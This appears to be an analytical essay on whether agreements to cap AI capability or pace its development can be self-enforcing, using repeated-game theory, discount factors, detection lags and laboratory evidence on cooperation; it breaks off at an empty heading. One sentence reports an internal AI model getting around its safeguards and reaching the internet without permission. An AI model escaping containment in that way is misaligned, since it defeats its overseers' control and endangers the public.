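# Time horizons and discounting in keeping AI restraint agreements

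## What is an AI capability cap, and who would have to keep it?

An AI capability cap is an agreed limit on how capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems may become, or on how fast they may advance. The developers of the most capable systems, called frontier systems, would have to keep it, and so would the governments of the countries where those developers work. These parties would be a few American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI), their Chinese competitors and, most importantly, the American and Chinese governments.

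Calls for such a cap multiplied in 2026, as AI companies began using their own systems to help build the next ones and some of their executives warned that AI could advance faster than anyone's ability to control the results. But no higher authority can force the United States or China to honour a cap, and American companies have so far only asked Congress for a law that would hold them to one. Without an enforcer, a cap lasts only while each party expects to gain more from keeping it than from breaking it. The gains from breaking it come sooner than the gains from keeping it, so whether it lasts depends greatly on how much weight governments and companies give to the future. Upcoming elections, changes of leader, pressure from investors and the belief that very advanced AI is close can all change that weight.

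### A ceiling or a speed limit

Under the simplest cap, no party builds a system above a stated level of ability. A cap set at roughly human level would allow AI that matches skilled people at intellectual work but rule out AI that goes far beyond them. In the OpenAI essay *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose a looser version that limits how far AI may exceed people. They want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds, and their ceiling would rise as confidence in safety techniques increases. They assume that AI will pass human ability and leave open by how much.

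The parties to a capability cap must agree on how to measure capability. Altman and Brockman favour perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts the next piece of a text. At a perplexity of 10, the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely continuations. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so the cap would be a minimum allowed perplexity. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a week earlier that developers commit to common limits of this kind until they can monitor AI behaviour to a certain standard. He named neither a first limit nor a starting date, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. A perplexity figure alone also can't identify human-level ability, because people and models are good at different things. The parties would have to negotiate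 that point, and a vague definition would leave them arguing later about whether anyone had exceeded the cap.

A speed limit restricts how fast AI advances but not the level it eventually reaches. Its best-known advocate is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who is particularly worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) includes a speed limit on that process among five principles for an American law. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a newly trained model may help build the next one, which a qualified agency could extend. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six, however fast training becomes. The waiting period would not limit how much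 more capable each generation could be than the last.

Amodei's wider term is pacing, which means holding AI development to the speed at which safety measures advance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he explained that companies could keep training models but would have to take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would have to confirm that they had. He has also argued that a speed limit would be a smaller sacrifice for rival states than it seems, because going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. In The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*, he compares it to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers and left each side its deterrent. Even so, he ranks a speed limit among the harder international agreements to reach. He considers common testing before release and a ban on a few plainly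 dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, easier to agree on, and only a broad slowdown or pause harder.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, thinks research is unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from public deployment, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This would be weaker than a capability cap, because a company that keeps a powerful model from the public can still use it to build a stronger one.

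### Why the parties would have to enforce a cap themselves

Breaching either form of cap means developing AI beyond the limit, openly or in secret, while others keep to it. The consequences depend on whether anyone can punish the breach. If Congress passed Amodei's waiting period into law, an American company that ignored it would face regulators and courts, and its directors would weigh the penalty like any other legal risk. Without such a law, the companies would have only each other's promises to rely on.

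AI companies may not even be able to put a promise of restraint into a contract. Competitors who agree to hold back their products can violate antitrust law, and courts will not enforce an illegal agreement. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Altman has said that OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before it works on safety. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, opposes such an exemption. According to The Times of Israel, he wrote that a small group of commercially aligned companies should not write the rules for such an important technology.

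The United States and China could sign a treaty capping AI capabilities, but no court could force either country to comply, and either could withdraw. Any cap between them would therefore have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each country keeps it because doing so is in its own interest. The same is true of a cap between companies unless it is backed by law.

An American statute would bind Anthropic and OpenAI but not their Chinese competitors, which limits what it can do. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei says that lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. So an enforceable national cap could delay American developers by perhaps a year. A longer delay would also require China's restraint, which would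 again depend on a self-enforcing agreement.

### The choice in a single round

Suppose two parties have agreed on a cap, and each must decide once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to keep it. If both keep it, they avoid the dangers of a race and neither falls behind, so each gets a payoff of C = 3. If only one breaches, it gains a lead over the other and gets B = 5, while the party that kept the cap gets 0, the worst payoff. If both breach, they face all the risks of a race without either gaining a lead, and each gets N = 1. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters in a single round.

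| | The other party keeps the cap | The other party breaches |
|---|---|---|
| **One party keeps the cap** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **One party breaches** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

*The first number in each cell is the payoff to the party on the left, the second the payoff to the other.*

If the other side keeps the cap, the party on the left gets 5 by breaching and 3 by keeping it. If the other side breaches, the party on the left gets 1 by breaching and 0 by keeping the cap. Breaching gives the higher payoff in both cases, so a party that cares only about its own payoff does not need to guess what the other will do. The other party reasons the same way, so both race and each gets 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had kept the cap.

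Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story in which police question two suspects separately. Each suspect gets a lighter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both stayed silent. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the name to the AI companies because slowing down alone would put any one of them at too great a disadvantage. Similarly, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

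The order of the payoffs is still an assumption about how the parties see their interests, and it could be wrong. Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control. A company that shared this preference and believed a breach would lead to loss of human control would value a breach at less than 3. It would not be tempted to breach the cap as long as it trusted the others to keep it, so it would need reassurance more than deterrence. President Trump seems to hold nearly the opposite view. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", which would put the value of a successful breach far above 5. The table describes parties between these two positions, who fear a race but would like to be ahead in one.

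### What changes when the choice comes round again

Developers plan one training run after another, and with each run they would decide again whether to keep an AI capability cap or exceed it. Game theory models this kind of situation as a repeated game, in which the same parties face the same choice many times and can respond to what the others did before.

Suppose each party keeps the cap until the other breaches it, then races permanently. A party that breaches in the first round collects 5, then 1 in every later round because the other side has stopped holding back. If both keep the cap, each collects 3 per round. After one round, breaching is ahead by 5 to 3. After two rounds the totals are level at 6, and after three, keeping the cap is ahead by 9 to 7. That lead grows by 2 with every further round. The only punishment for breaching is the loss of the other side's restraint.

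For this to work, the other side has to notice the breach, and at present it might not. OpenAI's leaders complain that they make consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other companies work to comparable standards. The parties must also expect the game to continue. If both know which round is the last, nothing deters a breach in that round, so both will race in it. Keeping the cap in the round before then brings no reward either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the cap fails from the start. Finally, the running totals above count a payoff in the third round as equal to one in the first, but few governments or companies value them equally. The discount factor is the share of its present value that a payoff keeps when it comes one round later. A party with a low discount factor may breach the cap to get the 5 and accept what follows.

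### Restraint as of December 2026

The leading companies and the two governments have signed many documents on this subject since July, but none of them caps AI capability. In the first, the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. One signatory, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like the companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government becomes involved.

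Amodei's September essay went further and proposed a plan in three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators access like that of employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek coordination with authoritarian ones. Only the second and third steps could contain a cap, and Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first. Within hours, Musk posted "Dario is right" and Altman agreed that pacing was needed. Altman also promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work. None of them accepted a limit on what his company might build. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the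 government, and said that if they didn't, people would know the proposal was an attempt to capture the regulators, Berkowitz reported.

Seventeen days after the essay, on September 29, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. They agreed to run internal controls on their models, have an internal team and an independent auditor check those controls, and put a board committee in charge of the whole process. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that the agreement is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". The accord also has no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A signatory could honour every clause and still train the most powerful model it can, as fast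 as it can. If the accord helps with a cap, it will be through the signatories' promise to meet regularly and set standards. Altman has already suggested that a discussion of perplexity limits could serve that purpose, Mint reported.

The United States and China have agreed on less, and neither has promised the other to limit or delay what it builds. In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. On November 10, ahead of another meeting between the two leaders in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports these steps alongside Trump's remark in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve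 American leadership. Warnings and shared test methods could help the two governments trust a cap if they ever agreed on one.

Some companies have slowed down on their own. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Anthropic announced on November 30 that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and wait 14 days before using any new frontier model in research on more capable successors, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* These measures limit development, which the accord does not, but they are not agreements, because no competitor promised anything in return and either company can resume when it likes without breaking a promise to anyone.

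In the table, a company that pauses while others carry on is in the worst cell. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and November 18, by Freedom Bunker's count, and OpenAI says that its own pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI and Anthropic paused anyway, which suggests that the payoffs are somewhat less stark than in the table, at least for short delays. Each also had its own reason to pause. OpenAI had a security failure to repair, and Anthropic wanted better protection for the new model before training it. A few weeks of such work may benefit a company whatever its competitors do. The pauses are therefore weak evidence that either company would keep a cap for years if it could take the lead by breaking it.

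## How much must the parties value the future for a cap to hold?

In the payoff table, if later payoffs count in full, a party earns more in total by the third round from keeping a capability cap than from breaching it. If later payoffs count for less, a cap can still hold when each party values a payoff one round from now at least half as much as the same payoff today. A cap is harder to sustain when breaches are discovered slowly, when a leader expects to leave office soon, or when the cap has a fixed expiry date. But a party that expects to lose from its own breach, even while the others keep to the cap, has reason to comply however little it values the future.

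### The folk theorem

The general result behind these claims is the folk theorem, which applies to a game that the same parties repeat with no known end. Each party has a floor, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold it when it responds as well as it can. In the table the floor is 1, because a party that races gets at least 1 whatever the other does. If the parties discount the future little enough, any pattern of conduct that gives each of them more than its floor on average can be an equilibrium, meaning that no party can do better by departing from it alone. Mutual restraint qualifies because it gives each party 3.

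The simplest version comes from Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971). As Fudenberg and Maskin describe it in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (1986), the parties keep to the agreement until someone breaks it, then switch permanently to the single-round equilibrium, which in the table is mutual racing. The threat is credible because once both sides race, neither gains by stopping alone. Fudenberg and Maskin extended the result to harsher punishments, which the parties carry out because they would be punished themselves if they didn't. Harsher punishments would not help the cap in the table, since racing already holds the other side to the lowest payoff that can be forced on it.

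The theorem shows that restraint is possible but does not guarantee it. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium however patient the parties are, because a party that expects the other to race forever does best to race too. In a prisoner's dilemma that Fudenberg and Maskin use as an example, racing in every period is the only equilibrium when the discount factor is below one half. At one half, many other equilibria appear, including mutual restraint backed by the threat of racing.

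Sufficiently patient parties could also sustain lopsided outcomes. If one party kept the cap in every round and the other exceeded it in every second round, their average payoffs would be 1.5 and 4, and the arrangement could hold because both are above the floor of 1. Two patient governments would therefore still have to settle which outcome to expect of each other. A written agreement can help them do that, even though no court will enforce it.

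### The critical discount factor

Game theorists call Friedman's strategy grim trigger. We can calculate how much patience it takes, measured by the discount factor δ, from the payoffs in the table: C = 3 for mutual restraint, B = 5 for breaching alone and N = 1 for a race.

A party that keeps the cap collects C in every round. The second payment is worth δC today, the third δ²C, and the whole stream adds up to C/(1 − δ). A party that breaches collects B once and N in every later round, which is worth B + δN/(1 − δ). Keeping the cap pays at least as well when

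C/(1 − δ) ≥ B + δN/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives C ≥ (1 − δ)B + δN, and solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (B − C)/(B − N).

The right-hand side is the critical discount factor, the lowest at which keeping the cap is worth at least as much as a breach. Here it is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5, where both have a present value of 6. At a discount factor of 0.4, a breach is worth 5.67 and keeping the cap is worth only 5. At 0.8, keeping the cap is worth 15 and a breach is worth 9.

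A bigger prize raises the critical discount factor, which would be 0.9 if breaching alone were worth 21 instead of 5. A more dangerous race lowers it slightly, to 0.44 if N were 0.5 instead of 1. The formula also assumes that the other side can still respond to a breach, which would be impossible after a permanent victory.

Racing for ever also hurts the party that carries out the threat, whose payoff falls from 3 to 1. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, pointed out that players who can renegotiate after a breach may not go through with such a punishment. A government that expects forgiveness has less to fear from breaching. If the parties race for a fixed number of rounds after a breach and then return to the cap, a single round would not deter any party that discounts the future at all. Two rounds would deter a party with a discount factor of at least 0.62,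 three rounds 0.54 and four rounds 0.52. Most of the deterrent effect therefore comes from the first few rounds, provided the parties carry them out.

### When a breach stays hidden

These calculations assume that the other party notices a breach by the end of the round and responds in the next. If the detection lag is longer and the breach goes unseen for k rounds, the breacher collects B for all of them before its payoff drops to N. The same steps then lead to

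δᵏ ≥ (B − C)/(B − N).

The left-hand side is the present value of a payoff k rounds away. With the table's numbers, the cap holds only if the breacher values the round in which the response arrives at least half as much as the present one.

| Rounds before the others respond | Lowest discount factor at which the cap holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.84 |

Fudenberg and other game theorists proved that players of the prisoner's dilemma can still cooperate despite delays in observing each other, if they wait long enough before responding, as *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026) notes. But the proof only establishes that cooperation is possible, and the table shows how quickly the required patience rises.

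AI companies can make a lot of progress without their rivals seeing it, because they use new models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two AI firms that each choose how fast to develop. In one version, a firm sees its rival's internal progress only after a fixed lag. The longer the lag, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds, and the harder it is for the two to sustain a slower pace.

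In practice the parties would not know the detection lag in advance. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, treats discovery as a matter of chance. In his model of two countries that have agreed to pause, one can advance in secret, and the other can restore an even contest only if it finds out in time to restart its own programme. He assigns payoffs of 2.5 to mutual restraint, 3.2 to a breach that goes unanswered in time, and 1.0 to the contested race that follows timely discovery. If q is the chance of timely discovery, a breach is worth 3.2 − 2.2q on average, which equals the payoff from mutual restraint when q is about 32 percent.

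That 32 percent is (B − C)/(B − N) calculated with Gan's payoffs. The same ratio gives the minimum weight on the future in the repeated game and the minimum chance of discovery in Gan's model. With the payoffs in the table, that minimum chance would be 50 percent. Gan adds that at 32 percent, a secret advance would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Inspections that make a breach unprofitable on average may therefore be far too weak for a government that wants to be sure of stopping one. He leaves discounting out of the main calculation but notes that including it would raise the monitoring required, because late discovery deters an impatient breacher less.

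The table's payoffs can show how much more closely an impatient party must be watched than a patient one. Suppose that the others have the same chance of discovering a breach in every round, and that the breacher collects 5 a round until they do. The cap then holds if that chance is at least (1 − δ)/δ. This is about 5 percent for a party with a discount factor of 0.95, 41 percent at 0.71, and 85 percent at 0.54.

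### The effective discount factor

A leader may care a great deal about the future but expect to have no stake in it. To allow for this, game theorists multiply the discount factor by the chance that the relationship continues, which gives the effective discount factor.

For example, a government leader might decide each year whether to keep a cap. Purely out of preference, the leader values next year's payoff at 95 percent of this year's. The leader has a 50 percent chance of still being in office in two years, or about 71 percent per year. The cap has an 80 percent chance of still being useful next year, because progress outside it, such as a much cheaper training method or a capable developer in a third country, could make it useless. Next year's payoff matters to the leader only if the leader is still in office and the cap is still useful, so the effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.71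 × 0.80, or about 0.54.

This is just above the critical value of 0.5. The cap holds if the other side discovers and answers a breach within a year, but fails if that takes longer than about 13 months. For the cap to hold, the other side would also have to race for at least four years after a breach before returning to it.

| Leader's situation | Patience | Staying in office | Cap keeps its point | Effective discount factor |
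|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Perfectly patient | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Counts the years after leaving office in full | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Faster progress outside the cap | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.47 |

*With a critical discount factor of 0.5 and a response after one year, the cap fails only in the last row.*

Pure impatience is only a small part of what weakens the cap. Persuading the leader to value the future as highly as the present would raise the result only from 0.54 to 0.57, whereas a somewhat higher chance of outside progress would make the cap fail.

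The numbers in the running example are illustrative, and its most questionable assumption is that the leader gives no weight to anything after leaving office. Many leaders still care about their country, their party or their reputation after they leave. Under that assumption, the future losses from a breach are worth about 1.2 times the immediate gain. If the leader gave the years after departure half the weight of years in office, the losses would be worth about 2.2 times the gain, provided that the next leader would keep the cap too. The example also treats the three factors as independent and constant, and assumes that once outside progress has made the cap pointless, a party that kept it is no worse off than one that breached it. If a past breach still gave a lasting advantage then, the parties would have to be more patient than the formula implies for the cap to hold.

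Economists who model AI races often represent the chance of an ending in a similar way. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. The model has no separate discount factor. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and the game ends when it arrives. The expected number of rounds before AGI arrives is p/(1 − p), which is four when p is 0.8 and one when p is 0.5. When p is close to 1, grim trigger can sustain restraint as long as mutual restraint gives a higher payoff per round than mutual acceleration. As p falls, the prize for reaching AGI first matters more.

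In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm discounts its future profits for time and for the chance that a disaster will have wiped out both firms. The risk of disaster rises with the gap between the most capable firm and the level that safety research has reached, so firms that race shorten their own expected future. If profits grow by 10 percent a year when both firms race, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed, then pacing development to match safety gives up 5 percentage points of growth a year. The two firms do better pacing than racing if racing carries an effective disaster risk above 5 percent a year.

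That comparison covers only what is best for the two firms together. Fudenberg and Koh also examine what each firm would choose for itself, by looking for equilibria in which the firms respond only to the current state of the race. Of racing and lasting joint pacing, only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low, both are in the middle range, and only pacing is when the risk is high. A lower discount rate widens the range of risks at which pacing is an equilibrium. So patience matters even in a model where a disaster would ruin both firms, and over part of that range the firms could still end up racing.

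### The least patient party decides

Every party has to find the cap worth keeping, so a patient government can't make up for an impatient one. If one party has an effective discount factor of 0.9 and the other 0.4, the second will breach even if it expects the first to hold back. The first can foresee this and will race from the start to avoid the payoff of 0. In Gan's model, too, monitoring must be strong enough to deter whichever country is harder to deter. A cap among several companies is more vulnerable to breach, because each additional company may be less patient than the rest.

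The parties can compensate for a difference in patience by giving the less patient party better terms. A party with a discount factor of 0.4 would keep a cap that gave it 3.4 per round instead of 3. If the extra 0.4 came out of the other party's share, the patient party would be left with 2.6 and would need a discount factor of 0.6, which it has. Impatience can therefore be a bargaining advantage. A government that expects such concessions has a reason to exaggerate how little it cares about the future, which would make it harder to tell whether a cap is fragile or the government is just bargaining hard.

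### A known last period

However patient the parties are, a cap with an expiry date could unravel from the end, as any game with a known last round does. Gan discusses Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal in which the United States and China pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. In 2039, neither country could punish a breach by ending the pause, because it would be about to end anyway. Unless something after 2040 depended on how the two had behaved, they would lose their reason to hold back in 2039, and then in each earlier year.

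An uncertain ending avoids this unravelling because there is no known last round from which to reason backwards. The chance of an ending then lowers the effective discount factor. The unravelling also requires a breach to benefit the breacher before the end. In a 36-month pause in Gan's example, a secret programme started in roughly the last four months would not catch up with the leader before the scheduled restart. It could still give the breacher a better starting position, but the temptation would be smaller than in the simple table.

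Fudenberg and Maskin also point to games that have more than one equilibrium in a single round. Suppose that in the final period AI has become so dangerous that neither party wants to race unless the other does. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are then both equilibria of that period, so the parties can agree to hold back if nobody has breached before and to race if somebody has. A party that breaches in the period before would then lose the benefits of mutual restraint in the final one, and reasoning backward from the final period no longer starts with a certain breach.

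Doubt about the other party's character can also sustain a cap that has an expiry date. If there is a small chance that a rival is the kind of party that keeps its word until the other side breaks theirs, an ordinary rival gains from acting the same way, because that reputation keeps the other side cooperating. Altman and Brockman's statement that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control could help a cap in this way even if competitors only half believe it. But doubt doesn't guarantee mutual restraint, because Fudenberg and Maskin show that almost any outcome above the floor is possible in a long finite game, depending on what kind of unusual behaviour the players suspect.

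### When no patience is needed

If a party does worse by breaching alone than under mutual restraint, B − C is negative, and so is the critical discount factor. Even a party with no regard for the future would then keep the cap if it trusted the others to do the same. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium, because no party wants to be the only one holding back.

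In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence has this form. They start from two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and put their own survival first. On those assumptions, they argue, a rival would have good reason to attack before the project was finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's military could also destroy the state that built it if it escaped control. Even under control, it would give a few people inside that state enough power to end its democracy.

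Katzke and Futerman's payoff table, read the way their argument requires, gives each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees at least a one-in-nine chance that the other will. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. But they chose the payoffs to illustrate the argument rather than estimating them, and one of their own examples shows how easily fear of a rival can outweigh fear of losing control. The United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If the US government considers those outcomes equally bad, it will race.

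Abraham and colleagues calculate where the line between the two situations falls. Suppose a cautious country has a 30 percent chance of reaching AGI first when its rival accelerates. Accelerating against a cautious rival then raises a country's own chance from 50 to 70 percent. If arriving first is worth 10 more than arriving second, acceleration gains 2 on average. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if the shared harm from a riskier AGI is below 2, and a problem of trust if it is above 2. The calculation assumes that both countries agree on all these quantities. A later RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), extends a model of the race to include risks that build up over time, such as misuse and proliferation, and concludes that they too could create conditions for cooperation.

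Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, make a similar comparison but allow for a state that would pause even if its rival raced. They measure how bad losing control would be relative to how good a safe win would be, and assume a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if the winner raced. Their thresholds below are for two equally capable states when the winner takes everything and the better-placed state is very likely to win. If losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both race. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause. Above that, each pauses whatever the other does. Doubling the model's measure of technological uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then does less to secure a win.

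The results in *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, depend on some generous assumptions. Roussel and colleagues assume that pausing removes the risk of catastrophe completely, and that two states that both pause keep the same chances of an eventual safe victory. A moratorium that postponed that victory indefinitely would be less attractive. The model also covers a single decision, so it can't show whether a state that chose to pause would keep doing so. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. Still, Roussel and colleagues do not claim that governments already see pausing as in their interest. They write that investment levels and competitive rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to gain more from racing than they risk.

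Gan, writing six months later, still models the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, even though he includes a substantial danger of catastrophe. He assumes the risk is 10 percent if both countries pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Breaching alone is still worth more than mutual restraint, because he values control over the future at four times survival without it. But if the risk from a lone breach were 35 percent and everything else stayed the same, the value of breaching alone would fall from 3.2 to 2.45, just below the 2.5 for mutual restraint, and the game would become a trust dilemma.

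Nobody can measure that risk nearly this precisely, so two governments could easily believe they are in different situations. A government that put the risk at 35 percent would need only reassurance that the other was holding back. If it put the risk at 20 percent, it would be tempted to breach, and whether the cap held would depend on its patience and how closely the other government could watch it.

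## Do people and firms keep agreements better when the future weighs more?

In laboratory repeated games, people cooperate more when they are more likely to meet again, especially once they have had some practice. But many still defect when the discount factor is above the critical level at which cooperation could last. They cooperate in large numbers only when cooperating is worth the risk even for someone who doubts that the other player will cooperate. Evidence from outside the laboratory is thinner. More patient policy-makers tend to favour larger treaties, and price-fixing cartels seem to depend more on their members' own circumstances than on general interest rates.

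### Random endings and fixed ones

Experimenters can't easily change how much a person cares about the future, so most vary the chance that the game continues, which serves as the effective discount factor. Participants play for real money, and their choice between cooperating and defecting corresponds to keeping or breaching a capability cap.

If people cooperate more in games that are likely to continue, the reason could simply be that those games tend to last longer. To separate the effect of likely continuation from that of length, *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) compared two kinds of session with 390 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. In one, a participant rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game went on, with a chance of zero, one half or three quarters. In the other, everyone knew that the game would last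 exactly one, two or four rounds, the average lengths that those chances produce.

After the participants had played a few games, they cooperated about 9 percent of the time when there was no chance of a second round, 27 percent when the chance was one half, and 37 percent when it was three quarters. Cooperation depended on whether the ending was random as well as on the game's length. In the first round, 46 percent cooperated in games with a three-quarters chance of continuing, compared with 35 percent in games with exactly four rounds. By the fourth round, cooperation was 35 percent in the random-ending games but only 11 percent in the fixed-length games, because those players knew it was the last round.

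Dal Bó also used two payoff tables whose critical discount factors work out at 0.54 and 0.45, on either side of a one-half chance of continuing. Both players cooperated in 19 percent of rounds when that chance was above the critical value, and in 3 percent when it was below. A small change in incentives therefore had a large effect in the direction the theory predicts, although players who could have sustained cooperation mostly failed to do so.

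### Is restraint worth the risk?

A party can use the critical discount factor to decide whether to keep a cap if it is sure that the other side will keep it too. A party that is unsure also has to consider its payoff if it keeps the cap while the other side breaches. Experimenters account for that payoff with a stricter test called risk dominance. Restraint is risk dominant if following grim trigger is at least as good as racing from the start for a party that thinks the other side is equally likely to do either.

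In the payoff table, following grim trigger earns 3 in every round if the other side does the same, but 0 and then 1 in every later round if the other side races. Racing from the start earns 5 and then 1 in every later round, or 1 throughout if the other side races too. Adding up the two equally likely cases for each choice, restraint is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) + δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ) + 1/(1 − δ),

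which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.6. The critical discount factor was 0.5, so a party whose discount factor lies between the two would keep the cap with a partner it trusted but not with one it considered as likely to race as not.

The leader in the running example, with an effective discount factor of 0.54, is in that position. A party should keep the cap if it believes the other side will keep it with a probability of at least (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1), so a more patient party needs less trust in the other side. The minimum is about 74 percent for that leader, but only 19 percent for a leader who counts the years after leaving office in full and so has an effective discount factor of 0.76.

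In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) tested both thresholds on 266 New York University undergraduates. A lone defector earned 50 points, a lone cooperator 12 and two defectors 25 each. Two cooperators earned 32, 40 or 48 points each, and the chance of another round was one half or three quarters. Each participant played between 23 and 77 games with randomly drawn partners.

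| Chance of another round | Points for mutual cooperation | Critical discount factor | Risk-dominance threshold | Cooperation in first rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 10% |
| 0.50 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 19% |
| 0.50 | 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 39% |
| 0.75 | 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 26% |
| 0.75 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 61% |
| 0.75 | 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 85% |

In the second and fourth rows, the chance of another round exceeds the critical discount factor but not the risk-dominance threshold. Cooperation in these two treatments fell with practice, from 31 percent of opening moves early in the session to 22 percent later. In the three treatments where the chance exceeds both values, cooperation rose from 47 to 71 percent. But participants in the third row's treatment cooperated in only 39 percent of opening moves, even though their chance of another round was well above both values.

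*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) reports the same pattern in a much larger data set, which pools the choices of 2,415 people from 15 papers. By the fifteenth game, people cooperated in the first round 63 percent of the time where cooperation was risk dominant and 20 percent where it was not. Cooperation was common only where it was the better choice even for a player who thought the other would probably defect.

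One of the pooled experiments, by Kagel and Schley, used payoffs equivalent to those in the report's table and a three-quarters chance of continuing. At that discount factor, restraint is worthwhile if the other side is at least 20 percent likely to cooperate. Yet by the seventh game, only about half of the 114 students opened with cooperation. If governments behaved like these students, a cap that comfortably passed both tests could still fail.

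How much a party loses by holding back alone also matters a great deal. Suppose a party that kept the cap while its rival raced got −15 instead of 0 in that round. The critical discount factor would still be 0.5, but the risk-dominance threshold would rise from 0.6 to 0.9. Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo ran a session with equivalent payoffs, again with a three-quarters chance of continuing, and by the seventh game hardly any of the 20 participants opened with cooperation. One small session is weak evidence, but cooperation is also lower in the pooled data where a lone cooperator loses more. A government may fear falling behind in AI far more than it values mutual restraint, so a cap needs to protect a party that discovers it has been holding back alone.

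### What practice does to cooperation

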